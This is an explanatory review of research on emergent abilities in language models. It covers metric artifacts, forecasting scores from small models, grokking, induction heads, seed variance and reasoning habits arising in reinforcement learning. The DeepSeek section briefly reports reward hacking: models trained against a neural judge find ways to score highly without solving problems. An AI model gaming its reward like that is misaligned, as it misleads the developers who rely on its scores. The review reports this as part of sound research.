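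The p^L explanation applies to answers of several tokens, so it doesn't cover multiple-choice grading, which gives full credit if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability and none otherwise. Suppose that on every question with two options, a family of models gradually raises the probability of the correct one from 0.4 to 0.6. The score will go from 0 to 100% as the probability passes 0.5. The Brier score avoids this jump by measuring the squared error of the probabilities. In its simplest form, it improves only from 0.26 to 0.24 when the probability rises from 0.49 to 0.51. Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to re-score tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had jumped under multiple-choice grading, and the jumps disappeared.

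Schaeffer and colleagues looked for jumps across BIG-Bench using an "emergence score", which divides the total change in performance by the size of a typical step from one model to the next. Berti and colleagues object that this score can miss an obvious jump. If four models of increasing size score 5, 10, 20 and 90%, the total change is 85 points and the median step is 10, which gives 8.5, too low to count as a jump. They add that several tasks, including modular arithmetic and naming chemical elements, still show jumps when the metric changes.

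In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to produce jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they used a new metric that counted only the images reconstructed with an error below a fixed cutoff, the same networks appeared to gain the ability to reconstruct images suddenly. They got a similar result with networks that classify handwritten characters, by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly.

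The image tests show that a metric can create a jump by itself, but not that it did so in any particular language model. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* became more cautious on this point between preprint and publication. The April 2023 preprint said metric choice was "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. The published version said it was "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" and allowed that others might be genuinely abrupt. Stanford HAI's announcement, *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), had meanwhile said that language models "are not greater than the sum of their parts".

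### Whether partial credit answers the question

Wei replied that for arithmetic, only the whole answer matters. Someone who asks for 15 plus 23 wants 38, and a close answer like 37 doesn't help them. He also considered any scheme for partial credit arbitrary. This is a good reason to keep using exact match to judge what a model is useful for, but it doesn't settle how the underlying skill developed, which is what the re-scoring was about.

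Wei's other examples bear more directly on whether the metric produced the jumps. On the BIG-Bench task of turning phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, the loss itself bends sharply at a certain scale, and no scoring threshold could have caused that. On some other tasks, metrics that give partial credit rise at the same point as exact match. On others, larger models at first do worse and then suddenly much better, and Wei doubted that any change of metric would make such a curve look smooth. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that scores on two large exam benchmarks still show a threshold under the Brier score.

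The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts the mathematics but rejects the word "mirage". In Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), he compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle. With training, the athlete gradually jumps higher, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks have such a hurdle because they require a series of steps that must all be right. If a proof takes 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete it 12% of the time, and raising the per-step rate to 99% brings that to 82%. The sharp rise in completed proofs is a real change in what people can do with the model, even though its reliability at each step improved only a little.

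Barak also doubts that smooth improvement at each step makes such a task predictable. Before anyone has solved a problem, we may not know what steps it requires, so we can't measure a model's progress on them. A developer might therefore predict the next model's loss precisely and still not know which new problems it will solve.

The re-scoring was also done after the results were known. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), Sanmi Koyejo, the senior member of the Stanford team, called the transition "much more predictable than people give it credit for". Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, pointed out that the team had not explained how to tell in advance which metrics would show an abrupt improvement, or when, and said that in that sense the abilities were still unpredictable. Her objection is sound, because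 a forecaster has only the small models' results to work from.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

A year after the re-scoring, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) investigated why such forecasts kept failing. For *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, they studied five families of open models on multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the rank correlation between a family's results and training compute. A correlation of 1 would mean that the result improved with every increase in compute.

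The first score was the log-probability that a model gives to the text of the correct answer, out of everything it could have written. On a benchmark of science exam questions, about 90% of the questions had correlations above 0.75 with this score. The next step ignores everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to one, which left only about 40% of the questions above 0.75. The last step, marking the top option right or wrong, lowered the correlations again.

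Whether a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly depends partly on how it divides probability among the wrong options. Suppose it gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly, giving each wrong option 0.2, but incorrectly if it puts all 0.6 on one of them. Forecasting a larger model's score therefore requires predicting the probability it will give each wrong option as well as the correct one. Averaging over many questions doesn't solve this, because the changes in answers caused by shifts of probability among wrong options may not cancel out.

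Schaeffer and colleagues found that as compute increases, models usually assign more probability to both the correct and incorrect options. But even when the probability on the correct option was the same, the probability on the incorrect ones varied by several orders of magnitude. They suggest fitting a separate trend for every incorrect option on every question, but they don't know whether those trends would hold for larger models.

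The Brier score, which had removed LaMDA's jumps, also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, and switching to it did not restore the correlation with compute. A score can therefore change smoothly and still be hard to forecast.

### Forecasting scores from smaller models

In his 2023 reply, Wei called it an open question whether smooth measures on small models could predict a large model's exact-match score. OpenAI reported one success that year, using models with as little as a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to forecast its average log pass rate on a set of programming problems. Most later attempts first predicted the loss or a similar quantity from compute and then converted it into a benchmark score.

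Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tried a more direct method at Apple. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, in 130 experiments, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. With the amount of training data kept in proportion to model size, they found that accuracy Q, corrected for guessing, followed a simple formula in training compute C:

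−ln Q = A / C^α

A and α are positive numbers fitted separately for each benchmark. Krajewski and colleagues don't explain why the formula works, but for exact match it has the form we would expect from the 2023 argument. If accuracy is p^L, then −ln Q is L times the loss, so it follows a power law whenever the loss does.

They fitted the formula to runs with up to 6 × 10²¹ training operations and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, which consists of grade-school math word problems. In a comparison with two-stage methods, the direct formula was off by 1.5 points on average. The two-stage methods were off by more than 4 because errors in the first stage carried over into the second.

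This is good evidence that many benchmark scores are predictable over a modest range of compute once models have begun to succeed, but it is weaker evidence about emergent abilities. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than five points above chance because those results were too noisy, and their forecasts became reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differed between tasks. The range they tested is also narrow for studying emergence. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80% across a thirteenfold increase in compute, about twice the range of their forecasts. The formula also applies to only one mixture of training data at a time. When they trained similar models on general web text alone, scores on math and code stayed at chance.

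Other tasks don't follow such a simple curve. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, note that some scores level off and others get worse with scale. They trained a small neural network on the histories of 144 training runs instead of choosing a formula. Given the first fifth of a new run, the network predicted the model's accuracy on 66 tasks during the rest. Its average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the usual S-shaped curve, even though they had given that curve the true future loss. The curve's error was about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on familiar ones. But predicting the rest of a run whose early scores are known is easier than predicting a larger model's performance from small models that fail completely.

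Forecasters need some sign of progress in models that score near zero. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave each model solutions written by an expert or a stronger model. At every token, they recorded how highly the model ranked the solution's next token and how uncertain its prediction was. A model that can't solve a problem may still rank the right step highly when given the steps before it.

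They combined several of these measures to rank 18 reasoning models on benchmarks held back from the fitting. The average rank correlation with the true order was 0.81, compared with 0.54 for the best single measure and 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. The choice of a smooth measure therefore matters a good deal, and they needed results from other benchmarks to make it. In a separate test, Patel and colleagues predicted later accuracy within training runs over an 18-fold increase in compute, with about half the error of existing methods.

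Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) made the longest forecasts, in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. They made the benchmarks easier by giving models part of the solution. They either showed the model the beginning of a worked solution, showed it the whole solution with some words hidden, or let a stronger model that had seen the solution influence the choice of each token. They could vary the amount of help continuously, and accuracy rose smoothly as they increased it. More help had much the same effect as a larger model, so they fitted one curve to both and used it to predict the accuracy of a large model with no help.

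Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this on GSM8K with Delphi, an open family of models trained for studying scale. Without hints, models trained with fewer than 10²² operations scored close to zero. With half the words of the solution visible, every model above about 10¹⁹ operations scored more than 7%. Using the stronger model's help, they fitted a curve to models with at most 10²⁰ operations and predicted the score of a model with a thousand times as much compute to within 3 percentage points. That model scored 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same smaller models gave a prediction 13 points too low, and including models with up to 10²² operations barely improved it.

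Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints shown in the prompt or supplied by the stronger model reduced the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3. In one family, the ordinary curve, fitted to only two small models, predicted a score near 100% for the largest model, which scored 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points. So it is sometimes possible to forecast performance despite a flat stretch in a scaling curve, contrary to what Wei and colleagues inferred in 2022. The flat stretch may only mean that the test is too hard to measure what the small models can do.

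The method's forecasts are still quite uncertain. The Delphi forecasts averaged several training runs for most model sizes, and with only one run per size the mean error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. Van Adrichem and colleagues also chose the shape of their curve after examining how accuracy varied across models of all sizes, including the large ones they then predicted. A forecast made before the large model existed would be a stricter test. The hints also require a worked solution to every problem, so the method can't yet forecast success on unsolved problems.

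## Controlled training experiments: how an ability appears in a small model

A scaling curve compares finished models, usually one per size. It can't show when during training an ability appeared, what changed inside the network, or whether a second model of the same size would have turned out the same. Researchers can study these questions in models small enough to train many times. They save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and repeat the run with different random seeds, which mainly determine the starting values of the parameters and the order of the training text. They can also change one thing, such as the data or the network's design, and see whether the ability still appears.

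These experiments usually plot an ability against training steps, each of which adjusts the model's parameters once. A jump during training doesn't by itself prove that there is a threshold in model size.

### Grokking

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small networks on modular arithmetic, in which counting past the last number returns to zero, as on a clock. One task was division with 97 numbers, each represented by an arbitrary symbol. The network trained on half of the possible problems, with their answers, and was tested on the rest. It got nearly all its training problems right within 1,000 steps, evidently by memorizing them, since it had almost no success on the unseen problems until step 100,000. By about step 1,000,000, it got nearly all of those right too. Power and colleagues called this late jump "grokking".

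The delay depended on how many of the problems the network was trained on. With more training problems, its accuracy on those and on unseen problems rose almost together. Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most other changes tested.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network during the delay. They trained one to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs. The finished network placed each number at an angle on a circle and added two numbers by adding their angles. For a given frequency w, it computed

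cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and scored each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum. At a single frequency, some wrong answers score nearly as well. The network therefore added up the scores from five frequencies, and only the correct answer did well on all of them.

Nanda and colleagues could then measure how much each earlier checkpoint relied on those five frequencies. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorized the training problems and did not use those frequencies. Over the next 8,000 passes it shifted steadily from memorized answers to the circular method, although its loss on both seen and unseen problems hardly changed. The loss on unseen problems fell suddenly only after that, as weight decay removed the remaining memorized answers.

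Exact-match scoring can't explain this jump, because the jump also appears in the loss. It came at the end of a long, gradual change that ordinary tests did not detect. Nanda and colleagues could not have used their measures to forecast it, because they had to take apart the finished network, largely by hand, to learn what to measure. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research, researchers still typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

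### Induction heads

Most language models are transformers, which use components called attention heads to draw on earlier tokens when predicting the next one. For each token, a head assigns a weight to every earlier token and gathers information from each in proportion to its weight. These weights are the head's attention pattern.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and now reads "Mrs" again, an induction head makes "Dursley" more probable as the next token. It relies on a head in an earlier layer, which attaches to each token a record of the token before it. "Dursley" therefore carries a record of "Mrs", and the induction head attends to it when "Mrs" appears again. The rule works for any pair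 of tokens, including random ones.

At Anthropic, Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. They measured learning from context by how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gap widened from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction heads formed in the same period. The models became better at predicting repeated phrases and worse at some new ones. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the first mention of "Mrs Potter" became harder to predict because the model now predicted "Dursley" instead.

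To test whether the heads caused the gain, Olsson and colleagues altered the network so that a single layer could do the work of both heads. One-layer models, which had barely learned from context before, now learned from it, and deeper models began to do so earlier in training. In small attention-only models, switching off the induction heads after training removed almost all of the gain from context. The evidence for large models was weaker, because the researchers had only about 15 checkpoints per model and did not switch off any heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on artificial sequences, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance without their induction heads. A model with 3 billion still did somewhat better than chance, so it must have had other ways to use context.

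The results on induction heads look different when plotted against training time than against model size. Learning from context appeared abruptly during training, but the finished models with at least two layers all had about the same gap of 0.4, whatever their size. Plotted against size, the gap would jump between one layer and two, then stay flat.

These models learn to copy without being explicitly taught, but only if their training text contains repetition. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language in which sequences recurred, and all of them learned to copy. Ten more models trained on the same language without the repetition never did.

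### Attention patterns in the Pythia models

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (June 2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues looked for similar events in models trained on ordinary text. They studied four simple tasks using Pythia, an open suite of language models, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. Every run has 154 public checkpoints.

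| Task | What the model has to do | When the ability appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Finish the second copy of a string | In all ten runs at 160 and 410 million parameters; never in some smaller runs |
| In-context repetition | Complete a word that appeared earlier in the text | Early in training, even in smaller models |
| Pattern completion | Give the next entry in a numbered list | Earlier in larger models |
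| Indirect object identification | Say that John gave something to Mary, when the text has named both | Often not at all, even at about 124 million parameters |

Each task had a single prompt, and the ability counted as present if the model's most probable next token was correct. When a finished model succeeded, its earlier checkpoints were searched for the first one that also succeeded. Different runs of the same model size acquired the same ability at different times, and larger models acquired it earlier on average.

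The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Since probability is a continuous measure, the jump can't be an artifact of marking answers right or wrong. Checkpoints are 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens) apart for most of the 143,000-step run, so the change was fast relative to the whole run, but its shape between checkpoints is unknown. The ability appeared at somewhat different times for different prompts on the same task, so a benchmark that averages many prompts would rise less sharply.

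To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues gave the same prompt to the last checkpoint that failed and the first that succeeded. In the earlier model, they replaced one head's attention pattern with the later model's, left everything else alone, and recorded how much the probability of the correct token rose. They repeated this for every head and picked the 16 with the largest effect. Replacing all 16 patterns together gave the earlier model most of the later model's performance, and replacing fewer helped less.

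This shows that the earlier model could already do most of the rest of the task once it attended to the right places. But on simple tasks like copying, finding those places is most of the problem. The researchers also chose the heads using the same prompt on which they measured the improvement. However, results for several copying prompts suggest that the heads matter beyond that prompt. In the largest models, the top heads for two different prompts overlapped nearly five times as much as expected by chance.

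Baherwani and colleagues used artificial tasks to investigate why such patterns appear suddenly. In one, a small transformer received 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more. Each output bit depended on whether the number of 1s among three particular input bits was odd or even. Knowing only two of the three gives no information about the answer, so finding some of the right bits does little to reduce the loss. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time the model learned another output bit. The order in which it learned them varied with the random seed. When the researchers biased the model's attention toward the right bits from the start, it learned smoothly and almost at once.

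Longer inputs made the search harder. In a second task, each cell in a row depended on just three neighboring cells in the row before. With 512 cells per row, models made no progress in 10,000 steps, but with the same help with attention, their loss began to fall after about 100 steps. Models with more heads also learned faster, and Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a useful pattern independently. This may be why the larger Pythia models acquired abilities earlier, but those models also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the number of heads.

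### How luck can look like a threshold

A curve with one run per model size can be misleading if some runs of a given size acquire an ability and others don't. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied this by training small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and testing them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 models of each size, changing only the random seed. At many sizes, the scores formed a high group and a low group, with few in between.

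As size increased, the most common score jumped sharply. But the share of runs that scored above 20% mostly rose gradually, and so did the average score of those runs. To see how both can be true, suppose a successful run scores 90% and a failed one scores zero. If the share of successful runs rises gradually from 40% to 60%, the most common score jumps from zero to 90% when that share passes half.

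| Model size | Chance that a run succeeds | Most common score | Average over many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 0% | 9% |
| Second | 25% | 0% | 23% |
| Third | 40% | 0% | 36% |
| Fourth | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Largest | 80% | 90% | 72% |

The chance of success rises steadily, but the most common score jumps from 0 to 90% between the third size and the fourth. A laboratory that trained one model of each size would see a single jump from 0 to 90% about half the time, and that jump could come at any of the four steps. In most other cases the scores would go up and down.

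Zhao and colleagues found a real threshold, but at a smaller network size than the jump suggests. High-scoring runs first appeared at three layers in one series of networks and at two attention heads per layer in another. It took larger networks for most runs to succeed. The minimum size for an ability can therefore be well below the size at which a typical run shows it.

The scores still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer. This is evidence against the view that better metrics will always smooth out the jumps. The experiments also complicate the idea that an ability arrives at a fixed model size, because size mostly changed the odds that a model would acquire it.

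Training large language models from scratch hundreds of times was too expensive, so the researchers reset the top layer of two Qwen2.5 models to random values, using 80 different seeds, and trained them further. One-tenth of the new training data consisted of questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark. The models with 0.5 billion parameters split into a group that scored near zero and a group that scored at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. The models with 1.5 billion parameters all scored around 25% or better. A score near zero means that a model gave no valid answers, so this test mostly shows whether a model had relearned to answer in the multiple-choice format and is weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning.

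Other results suggest that luck matters less for broad benchmark scores. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which released most of the Pythia runs that Baherwani and colleagues used, found that average accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks was much the same across seeds. The only two clear outliers were runs with sudden rises in training loss. However, runs with similar scores often disagreed on individual questions, with agreement of about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Differences on particular questions can evidently cancel out in the average.

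The timing of some abilities also varies little. In Howe's 30 two-layer models, copying appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so the slowest run took only 1.31 times as long as the fastest. Seed variation could therefore explain jumps in published scaling curves, but measuring how much it contributed to a particular jump requires training more models of the same size. For GPT-3's three-digit addition, that would mean repeating the training runs for the models with 13 and 175 billion parameters.

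### Forecasting when an ability will appear

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to forecast an ability using only models that scored no better than chance. They fine-tuned these models, training them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models began to succeed at an earlier stage than models that saw only a few examples in a prompt, and training on more examples made them succeed earlier still.

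Snell and colleagues measured a model's progress by its training loss L. They described its accuracy on a task with a line that is flat until the loss falls to a certain value E, then rises:

accuracy = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

Here B is the score before the ability appears and A sets how steeply accuracy rises afterwards. They found that E shifts with the number of fine-tuning examples D according to

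E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are values fitted to the results. They fine-tuned weak models on different amounts of data, fitted the curve, and extended it back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. This gave the loss at which a model should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

They tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Using only checkpoints of the smallest model, they predicted to within 0.1 the loss at which the larger ones would begin to succeed on all four benchmarks they tried. They measured how far ahead the method worked by leaving out the later checkpoints. On MMLU, it still succeeded when the first model to show the ability had 4.3 times as much training compute as any model used for the forecast. This ratio was 3.9 for the math problems of GSM8K, 2.3 for judging whether sentences are grammatical,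 and 1.9 for commonsense questions.

These were tests on models that already existed. An error of 0.1 in the loss can also be large in practice. When Snell and colleagues applied the method to Llama 2 and a difficult programming benchmark, they predicted success at a loss only 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter model. They equated that loss with about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but had no larger Llama 2 model to check the prediction against. Still, the method can forecast an ability that ordinary prompting doesn't reveal, although over a much shorter range than the thousandfold forecast that van Adrichem and colleagues later made using hints.

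Howe forecast when a model would learn to copy within a single training run. Induction heads depend on an earlier head that attends to the previous token, so Howe used the formation of that head as a warning signal. The signal came a median of 975 steps before a model learned to copy, or about 15% of training. A signal based on loss came only 50 steps before. Howe fixed the rule in advance and tested it on new models, predicting a 300-step window for each. Copying appeared inside the window in all ten runs of a wider model and in nine of ten runs on a new artificial language.

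The same alarm failed in a language where attending to the previous token was useful for reasons other than copying. It went off in all ten models that Howe had prevented from learning to copy. Howe eliminated these false alarms by also requiring an early sign of copying in the model's behavior. But Howe could design this rule only because researchers already knew which heads copying depends on.

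### Applying the results to frontier models

One difficulty with larger models is that nobody knows the equivalent mechanism for most of their abilities. Baherwani and colleagues studied models with less than half a billion parameters on elementary tasks, and say it is an open question whether their findings extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities. Writing a program or running an experiment probably draws on many mechanisms, which may develop at different times. The researchers also discuss the hypothesis that a language model learns each of many small skills abruptly, while its overall loss falls smoothly because it averages over all of them. If so, an ability that combines many skills could improve gradually even if the model learned each skill suddenly.

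Grokking findings are even harder to apply to large language models. The networks that showed grokking trained on a small set of problems thousands of times, while most language models train on each piece of text about once. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) points out that the usual comparison between training and test accuracy is also invalid for these models, because they train on next-token prediction but researchers evaluate them on other tasks. Researchers looking for grokking in large models therefore have to define it differently, and any delay in generalization they find may not have the same cause as in the small networks.

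None of the forecasting methods has been shown to give reliable warning of a new ability at the frontier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that researchers cannot yet determine whether new methods will make emergence more predictable. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters because repeating runs on larger models was too expensive. In the small experiments, chance mattered most around the size at which models were just becoming able to learn an ability. If the same is true of the largest models, chance will affect their newest abilities most, and a developer who can afford only one full training run won't see how else it might have turned out.

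## Reinforcement learning runs: backtracking and self-checking in reasoning models

By 2025, researchers were also calling behavior "emergent" if it appeared during the training of a single model, without comparing models of different sizes. This training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and an algorithm makes rewarded answers more likely. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), for example, refers to the "spontaneous emergence" of long chains of thought and self-reflection.

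The small-model experiments also tracked abilities during training, but most of those models started from random parameters. A reasoning model usually starts as a base model trained on trillions of tokens of text, so researchers have to work out which abilities reinforcement learning added and which the base model already had.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, a model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI said o1 had learned through reinforcement learning to correct its mistakes and to try a different approach when the current one wasn't working. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy improved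 smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. But OpenAI published only a few of o1's chains of thought and hid the rest from users, so outsiders couldn't study how the backtracking had developed.

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a much fuller account four months later in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Developers had usually shown a model worked examples of reasoning before starting reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped this step for R1-Zero, one of the two models in the paper, because it suspected that human examples would limit what the model tried. It trained its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, directly on problems in mathematics, programming and logic. In the prompt, DeepSeek told the model to write out its reasoning before its answer, but did not suggest any strategy or ask it to check its work.

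R1-Zero received two equally weighted rewards. One was for a correct final answer, which a program checked against the known solution or, for code, by running tests. The other was for putting the reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek did not score the reasoning itself. It avoided using a neural network as a judge because models tend to find ways to get high scores from one without solving the problem.

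For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers. The training algorithm, called GRPO, compared each answer's reward rᵢ with those of the other answers in the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Training makes an answer more likely if its A is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose all 16 answers have the right format and four are correct. Each correct answer gets an A of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. If the correct answers tend to include backtracking, backtracking becomes more common, although nobody has rewarded it directly. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the question.

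R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. The average human contestant scored 37.8%. When DeepSeek sampled many answers to each problem and took the most common one, accuracy reached 86.7%. The 77.9% figure is from the version of the paper in *Nature*. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) records the 71.0% given in DeepSeek's first preprint.

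DeepSeek's other model, R1, scored slightly higher, at 79.8%. DeepSeek had first trained it on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style, partly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. So R1 is a poor test of whether such reasoning can develop without examples.

### The "aha moment"

As training went on, R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek published part of an answer in which an intermediate version of the model was solving an equation with nested square roots. After several lines of algebra, the model writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then starts again from the original equation. DeepSeek used "aha moment" for a sudden increase in the word "wait" during training, which it took to mark a distinct change in how the model reasoned. The phrase caught on, and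 within two months *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) reported the "emergence" of one in a much smaller model that answers questions about images.

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025) gives counts of reflective words across the whole training run. Three people chose the words, which included "wait", "mistake", "however", "verify" and "check". Their combined frequency rose gradually, to between five and seven times its starting level, but the use of "wait" rose abruptly. It was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

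Even that spike in "wait" may have an external cause. At step 8,200, at about the time the spike began, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes a jump in both accuracy and answer length to this change. DeepSeek would have to repeat the run without changing the limit to find out whether the change also contributed to the spike.

Longer answers also leave room for more words of every kind. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared R1-Zero with its base model on 500 competition-style math problems. The average correct answer grew eightfold, from 621 characters to 4,965. If the answers in DeepSeek's count grew by a similar factor, reflective words did not become a larger share of the text, and R1-Zero would have used more of them mainly because it wrote more.

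Some of the extra length may not reflect better reasoning either. Liu and colleagues point out that standard GRPO divides each answer's effect on training by the answer's length. A 1,000-token wrong answer therefore gets a tenth of the penalty per token of a 100-token one, which encourages long wrong answers. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with standard GRPO and, separately, with a version that omits this division. In both runs, answers grew longer as the model improved. Under standard GRPO they kept growing after the improvement had slowed, while the corrected version limited their length and made wrong answers much shorter. They did not retrain R1-Zero, so it isn't clear how much of its eightfold growth in answer length this bias explains.

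The behavior was not entirely unexpected, either. OpenAI had already announced that reinforcement learning taught o1 to change approach when stuck, and DeepSeek left out the human examples because it hoped that new ways of reasoning would develop without them. As far as its paper shows, DeepSeek did not forecast when particular habits would appear or what form they would take.

### Self-reflection before reinforcement learning

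*DeepSeek-R1* says that DeepSeek did not explicitly teach R1-Zero how to reason. That is true of the reinforcement learning, but the base model might already have picked up habits such as backtracking from its training text. Liu and colleagues checked this by running DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek had made R1-Zero. Earlier studies had found self-reflection only in other base models.

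Liu and colleagues gave several base models the same 500 math problems and looked for self-reflection in the answers. They searched for phrases such as "recheck", "think again" and "go over the steps", leaving out "wait" because it often appeared without real reflection. They also had GPT-4o-mini judge each answer. Both methods produced errors. For example, the phrase search flagged a solution that only tried one number after another, where "check again" was part of the procedure. The researchers therefore used each method to correct the other.

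Nearly all the base models showed some self-reflection, including DeepSeek-V3-Base. It wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" in an answer about Pascal's triangle, and "Aha!" in another answer when it noticed a useful identity. R1-Zero reflected more often, so reinforcement learning increased the behavior but did not create it. However, Liu and colleagues counted a question as showing self-reflection if at least one of eight answers did, so their results establish that the behavior was present but are weaker evidence of how common or useful it was.

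DeepSeek's later account of its training data helps explain where R1-Zero's backtracking came from. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero started from, was trained on a large amount of mathematics and code, including many examples of written-out reasoning. Some of the web pages also contained answers from OpenAI's models. The data ended in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1, so those answers can't have come from o1. But R1-Zero's training was free of worked examples only in its second stage, reinforcement learning. R1-Zero was not trained to backtrack in the sense that nobody selected examples for that purpose or rewarded the behavior, but its training data did contain reasoning it could have learned from.

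Liu and colleagues also found that comparisons with base models can exaggerate what reinforcement learning adds. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, averaged 26.5% on five math benchmarks with Qwen's standard prompt format and 38.2% when given only the question. After reinforcement learning it averaged 51.4%, which is 25 points above the first score but only 13 above the second. About half of the apparent improvement therefore came from recovering an ability that the prompt format had suppressed.

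### Why Qwen improved more than Llama

If reinforcement learning mostly strengthens behaviors a model already has, models with different behaviors should respond to it differently. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested this with two base models of similar size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. They trained both on Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can be combined to reach 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

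The two models started with similarly low scores. After about 30 training steps, Qwen began to write longer answers and its accuracy climbed. By the end of the 250-step run it solved about 60% of the problems, while Llama solved about 30%. Gandhi and colleagues then used GPT-4o-mini to look for four habits in the models' answers:

- verification, or checking an intermediate result
- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that isn't working
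- setting subgoals, or dividing a problem into smaller steps
- working backwards from the desired result

Even before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four habits more often than Llama, and more often than a larger Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The larger Llama showed them more often than the smaller one but still rarely backtracked. This suggests that training data matters more than size for backtracking, although Qwen and Llama differ in other ways too.

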